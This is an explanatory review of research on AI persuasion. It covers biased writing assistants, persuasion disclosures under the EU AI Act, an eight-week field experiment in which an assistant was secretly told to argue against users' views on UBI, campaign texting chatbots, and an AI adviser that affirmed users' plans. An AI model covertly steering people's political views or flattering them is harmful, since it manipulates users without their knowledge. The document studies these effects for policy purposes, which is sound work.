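In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. People who saw the assistant's biased suggestions moved towards its side, while the control group did not move, so a general drift in opinion cannot explain the result. Telling some participants about the bias before they wrote, and others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

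Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who used the auto-complete assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. This resembles the explanation-machine effect because people took one-sided reasons to be balanced. But they were using the AI as a tool, not listening to it as a speaker, so the impression of balance may have come from the suggestions themselves.

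The failed warning may have been weaker than those in the chatbot experiments. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says the team told people to be careful because the AI was going to be biased. By either account, the warning seems to have been about the quality of the suggestions rather than an attempt to persuade.

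| What the notice was about | Task | Effect on the attitude shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems may be biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Chat | Almost none |
| The writing assistant is biased (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Essay | No reduction |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Chat | 23–28% smaller |
| LLMs can have instructions to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Chat | About 46% smaller |
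| This chatbot has instructions to persuade you (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Chat | About 50% smaller |

Notices about persuasion worked better than notices about bias. People may respond more strongly to them because bias can be accidental, whereas an instruction to persuade means that somebody wants something from the listener. But the studies also differ in their topics, models and measures, so something other than the wording of the notices may explain the result.

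The task may explain why the warning failed for writing assistants. In a chat, people can respond with reasons for their own view, which helps to protect it. A writing assistant instead puts reasons for the other side into an essay meant to express the writer's own opinion. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. In all three cases, people partly persuade themselves, and a warning about the AI does not prevent this.

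*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, points to another difficulty. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. A careful writer can reject every bad suggestion and still end up with a one-sided essay, because the assistant never offers arguments for the other side. To prevent this, a warning would have to prompt people to look for missing arguments as well as check the ones they see.

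Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warning stayed on the screen throughout the chat, which may have helped. But Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning before the conversation, and it still worked.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Union's general rule for chatbots is the identity label. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies and other bodies that offer AI systems under their own names to design them so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, people must be told this clearly and no later than their first interaction. The duty does not apply when the AI's nature is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Fines can reach €15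 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, allow the exception for obvious cases only when there is "almost no doubt left". A provider cannot rely on its terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" for disclosure. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the guidelines recommend reminders where the risks are greater, as with financial or health advice.

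The article does not require a chatbot to disclose that it has instructions to persuade. The guidelines come closest in their section on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. Such agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Knowing who is behind a chatbot can help people guess its aim, but it may not keep them from being persuaded. Everyone in the British experiment was told that the chat was outreach from a campaign, and people who received no further notice still moved 12.6 points.

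Labeling a conversation partner as an AI has little effect on persuasion when people already know that it is one. In the British experiment, 98–99% of every group knew that their partner was an AI, and 29.5% of those without a notice falsely remembered seeing an AI label. Of the people with the label, 97.8% correctly recalled it, so few had overlooked it. Experiments with labels on written messages show the same lack of effect.

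The label can still be useful where people would otherwise mistake an AI for a human. According to the guidelines, people find it increasingly hard to tell the two apart, and knowing that chatbots exist does not mean recognising one. This applies more to a social media account posing as a voter than to a chat window full of polished paragraphs. A label can also keep people from being deceived about what they are talking to, which matters even if it doesn't change how much an argument persuades them.

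Writing assistants are largely exempt from the requirement to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, because text auto-completion is not a direct interaction under the guidelines. Such a notice would probably not have protected the users in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, since even a warning about bias made no difference.

### Objections to disclosing intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that the label identifying a chatbot as a machine should also disclose when it is meant to persuade. Their model is the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots but require advertisements to be labelled as political and to name their sponsor.

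People may stop noticing a disclosure once they have seen it many times. The guidelines call this risk "banner blindness" when discussing identity notices. Participants in both main experiments saw the warning in a single study, when it was new to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also made people look at the card for at least ten seconds, which few companies would do voluntarily. The warning's effect could therefore be much smaller in daily use. A notice that appears only when a chatbot has instructions to persuade might hold people's attention longer than one in every chat.

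A disclosure might still protect people in a way the experiments could not measure, because some people would close the chat as soon as they learned its purpose. Only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached one of the British cards left before the chat began, but paid participants have a reason to stay.

Dishonest operators are a harder problem because a disclosure of purpose depends on what the organisation using the chatbot chooses to report. A campaign could describe its aim as "informing voters about tax". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the notice with the chatbot's instructions, but would first have to know that the chatbot exists. If only honest campaigns disclose their aims, people may even come to trust a chatbot more because it has no notice.

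It is also less clear who should disclose that a chatbot is trying to persuade people than who should disclose that it is an AI. A company that offers a general chatbot knows the chatbot is an AI, but may not know that a customer has told it to promote a flat tax. In that case, the customer would have to make the disclosure.

Orchinik and Rand's general warning avoids some of these difficulties. A provider could show it in every chat without knowing what each customer wants, and a dishonest customer could not reword it. But it would also appear in harmless conversations, where people would soon learn to ignore it.

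Participants who saw the British intent disclosure rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and supported stronger penalties against it, by 0.35 points. The identity label had no such effect. These differences are modest, but together with a much smaller attitude shift they give even honest campaigns little reason to disclose their aims unless the law requires it.

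Finally, a warning can keep people from being persuaded by arguments that would have made them better informed. The British chatbot relied mostly on accurate claims, and the disclosure halved their effect. A health service that uses a chatbot to answer doubts about vaccines is also trying to persuade people, and disclosing this might make the chatbot's true statements less convincing. How much harm this does depends on whether people become more discerning or just more resistant. Unchanged trust in AI doesn't show which has happened, because people can keep their general opinion of the technology and still reject a true argument in a particular chat.

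Neither experiment deliberately varied whether the chatbot's claims were true. To test whether a warning also makes people doubt true claims, researchers could have an LLM argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others, and warn half of each group. If the warning reduced belief in the false claims much more than belief in the true ones, it would be helping people tell them apart. If it reduced both equally, its value would depend on how often persuasive chatbots tell the truth.

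## How much of the effect survives outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. In daily life people decide for themselves what to ask a chatbot, and anyone who wants to persuade them has to get their attention first, which is harder than persuading them.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an everyday assistant could change its users' opinions without their noticing. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones, such as web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant by doing tasks such as planning trips, and their trust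 in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group (1,422 people), the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when there was a natural opening. The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without these instructions. The third group (632 people) did too, but in the final survey they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

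The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. On a 0–100 scale, these effects would be roughly 1 and 12 points. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. The open conversation moved the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. The stealth persuasion moved it by 1 point, a shift that could easily be due to chance. The researchers measured both effects against people who had heard no argument, so a general drift in opinion cannot explain them.

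People generally recognised the open conversation as persuasion. When asked whether the assistant was trying to persuade them, they rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than the control group rated the chat about autumn. Their attitudes still shifted a long way, which supports the weak claim. The test was less strict than the British experiment, because everyone had consented to a study that might include persuasive information, which is much vaguer than an intent disclosure.

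### Why the open conversation had more effect

A chatbot that people saw through shifted their views much further than one that most hardly noticed, so concealment is evidently not what makes AI persuasive. But the experiment doesn't show that openness helps, because the two groups also differed in how much argument they received and how recently.

| | Stealth persuasion | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
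| People who encountered the topic | 60% | Everyone who had the chat |
| Words in sentences naming UBI, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| Time from argument to final rating | Up to eight weeks | Minutes |
| Rise in "trying to persuade me" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Attitude shift (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss, which nearly doubled that share. Even so, the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. It argued its assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person, at 54 words each, or roughly 65 words in eight weeks. That is less than a third of what people read in the open conversation.

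The gap is only partly due to many people receiving no argument at all. Among people the assistant did argue with, the estimated effect was twice as large, at 0.068 standard deviations, but still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The delay before the final survey explains some of the rest. Among people who had an opening to discuss UBI within a day of that survey, the corresponding estimate was 0.14, or about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomize who had a late opening.

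More mentions did not seem to make the assistant more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third of people predicted to give the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift more. The groups differed by only about one brief remark per person, so this comparison is little guide to the effect of frequent or lengthy arguments.

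A smaller test during the first four weeks suggests that hidden persuasion can work when people discuss the topic. The researchers paid participants to talk with the assistant about social media. With some participants, they instructed it to argue that social media benefits mental health and never to reveal this aim. With others, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks about UBI. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and was close to zero after nine weeks. The topics and comparison groups differ, but the result suggests that the effect was larger than for UBI mainly because the discussion was longer and more focused.

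The field experiment is a poor test of whether seeming neutral helps a machine persuade, because most people in the stealth group heard very few reasons to change their minds. A familiar assistant that mentions UBI while helping with a budget should sound more like someone explaining than a chatbot designed to argue does. If that impression alone were enough to change minds, the stealth group should have moved more than it did.

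### The risk of being noticed

A company could make hidden persuasion stronger by having its chatbot raise politics more often or argue at greater length, but users would then be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version in the field experiment, the stealth group rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher on bias, both on five-point scales. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though their trust in it and their actual use did not clearly change.

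Velez and colleagues describe a real case in which a chatbot was much less subtle. In May 2025, people noticed at once when Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball.

Several features of the field experiment should have made persuasion easier. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and everyday conversations about work and money give a chatbot chances to mention it. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers also paid people for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. On the other hand, a determined company could train a model to persuade, while Velez and colleagues only changed the model's instructions. They also cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the stealth effect was so small, so they don't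 know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

### What it costs to get people talking

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory experiments handle the first step by paying people for their attention.

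The researchers first compared chatbots with human persuaders under those favourable conditions. In an experiment with 5,198 people, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and the chatbot again had no advantage.

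The first experiment also tested the source effect by having the chatbot introduce itself as an AI to some people and as a human to others. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, which is further evidence against the strong claim.

To find out what it would cost to reach voters, the researchers advertised the chatbot through Meta, the owner of Facebook. They spent about $200 on a first advert that invited people to have a conversation, and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A second advert offered $1 for taking part. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two.

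The researchers assumed that conversations would have the same lasting effect as in the laboratory, adding one supporter for every 20 people. They then compared the cost with that of a YouTube video ad.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advert without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |
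| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all of the money went on getting people to talk to it. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per vote, but it would not make more people answer the advert.

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends heavily on the assumption that a video keeps only 1% of its laboratory effect on YouTube, where people pay less attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share, and used the lowest answer rather than the median, which was 14%. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. People who choose to talk to a chatbot probably do pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video to start. But people who came through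 Meta engaged less than those from the survey website, so the chatbot's effect should shrink somewhat too.

Chatbots would also have trouble reaching enough voters. The researchers estimate that showing the paid advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That could decide a close election, but a campaign would have to pay for an advert seen by half the adults in the country.

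### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 elections

American campaigns used persuasive chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections, mostly by text message. Tom Carroll's company Convos, for example, sends mass texts hoping to start conversations between voters and an AI trained on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). Voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about 50 by July 2026. A human usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies.

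One of the candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes him as personally opposed to AI, and he had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lack local support. He still used chatbots to text voters, hoping this would make them feel listened to. Some campaigns use the conversations mainly to record what voters care about, while others also try to change voters' minds.

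The best figures on how many people respond come from Vector Political, a company that sells the service. One of its partners told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred texts, close to the response rate for Chen and colleagues' paid advert. The partner also said that 5–10% of people reply. Both figures could be right if voters receive several texts each, or if many replies are too short to count as conversations, though a few people continue for hours.

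These chatbots don't fit the explanation-machine effect well. Campaigns train many of them to sound like the candidate, which removes whatever advantage a machine gets from appearing to have no stake in the outcome. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message if a virtual assistant is writing. That label could matter because recipients might otherwise think they were talking to a volunteer, but a text from a campaign already shows who wants the vote. None of these reports measured whether the conversations changed anyone's vote.

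### Trusted advice that did not change donations

People who talk to a chatbot and think highly of it may still not act differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was a human or an AI.

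People rated the AI as much more rational than the human advisers (*d* = 0.98), more trustworthy (0.92) and more convincing (0.91). Yet average planned donations were £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 after no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The published intervals imply that AI advice is unlikely to have raised planned donations by more than about £1 compared with no advice.

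This seems to conflict with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. The most likely reason is that that AI was instructed to raise money, while Maier and colleagues only asked ChatGPT to give advice. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how it would divide the £97 itself, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

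Other differences may have contributed. Maier and colleagues' participants stated a plan before they talked to an adviser, and most stayed close to it. They were also dividing a prize of nearly £100 that they might win, while participants in the contest were giving away part of a £1 bonus. Researchers could test how much the instruction matters by repeating the lottery with an AI told to raise as much money as possible.

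The result complicates the link between trusting a machine and changing one's mind. People who felt that their adviser agreed with them also found it less manipulative (*r* = −0.41 and −0.40 for AI and human advisers, though not necessarily in that order). An AI may therefore seem trustworthy partly because it goes along with people. If it pressed them to give more, it might raise more money but seem less trustworthy.

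### The dispute over "hypersuasion"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the persuasive power he expects from AI "hypersuasion". In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna describes this position as the view that AI persuaders will be significantly more effective than humans and are likely to cause serious political and social problems. One reason people give for this view is that an AI can tailor its message to each listener.

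Clark (2026) concludes in *Import AI 462* that AI is now better than humans at text-based persuasion "with real world consequences", based on the contest between AI and human debaters and canvassers. A campaign would have no reason to limit its AI in the ways that let the debaters catch up. But tailoring messages to individuals has added little in most experiments, and the people in the contest had agreed to talk.

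McKenna takes a middle position, doubting that AI will ever be much more persuasive than humans. People are generally alert to signs that someone is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, which may limit how far any persuader can move them. The contest with debaters counts against that prediction, but McKenna's main worry is scale. Anyone with the money and skill to build a persuasive AI can use it on a huge scale, so a few powerful companies or groups could supply most of the arguments that people encounter on important issues, even if each argument were no better than a human's.

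The explanation-machine effect would weaken McKenna's case for a limit. If people look for bad motives in a speaker and believe that a machine has none, their usual alertness won't protect them. McKenna treats AI as a tool and attributes the intention to whoever deploys it. People would be protected only if they thought about that person or company during the conversation, and the experiments with warnings suggest that many need a reminder to do so.

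Simon is more sceptical about real-world influence. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder, and shifting a view they already hold harder still. The AI Security Institute, a British government body whose researchers worked on the largest persuasion experiments, also considers the real-world impact uncertain. The field experiment and the response to adverts and campaign texts support Simon's point about attention. They provide less evidence about firmly held views, since most people don't have firm views on UBI.

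### When people ask for the explanation

One reply to Simon's argument about attention is that nobody needs to lure people into a conversation if they already bring their questions to a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot what a ballot measure would do has requested an explanation, so they are likely to hear the answer as one even if they hold no special belief about machines.

Such questions make up a small share of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Around 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. On the researchers' own platform, 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms.

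Even a small share of chatbot conversations can be a large number. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. If each user had one conversation a day and 5.75% of those touched on politics, that would be about 7 million political conversations a day. This is only an illustration, because it applies a rate from one American service to users around the world, but few campaigns have enough canvassers to hold that many conversations.

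However, the people who ask may be hard to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be unusually interested in politics, and such people tend to have firmer opinions. The field experiment can't settle this, since its assistant mostly brought up UBI in conversations about something else. The social media test is more relevant because participants raised the topic themselves, though for pay, and the hidden slant did shift their views.

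A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would also leave evidence. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers had become more political. Such an audit would be harder to interpret if the slant came from outside the company. Campaigns can try to influence the websites that chatbots search so that their claims appear in the answers. The chatbot would then have no instruction to persuade anyone, so there would be nothing to include in an intent disclosure.
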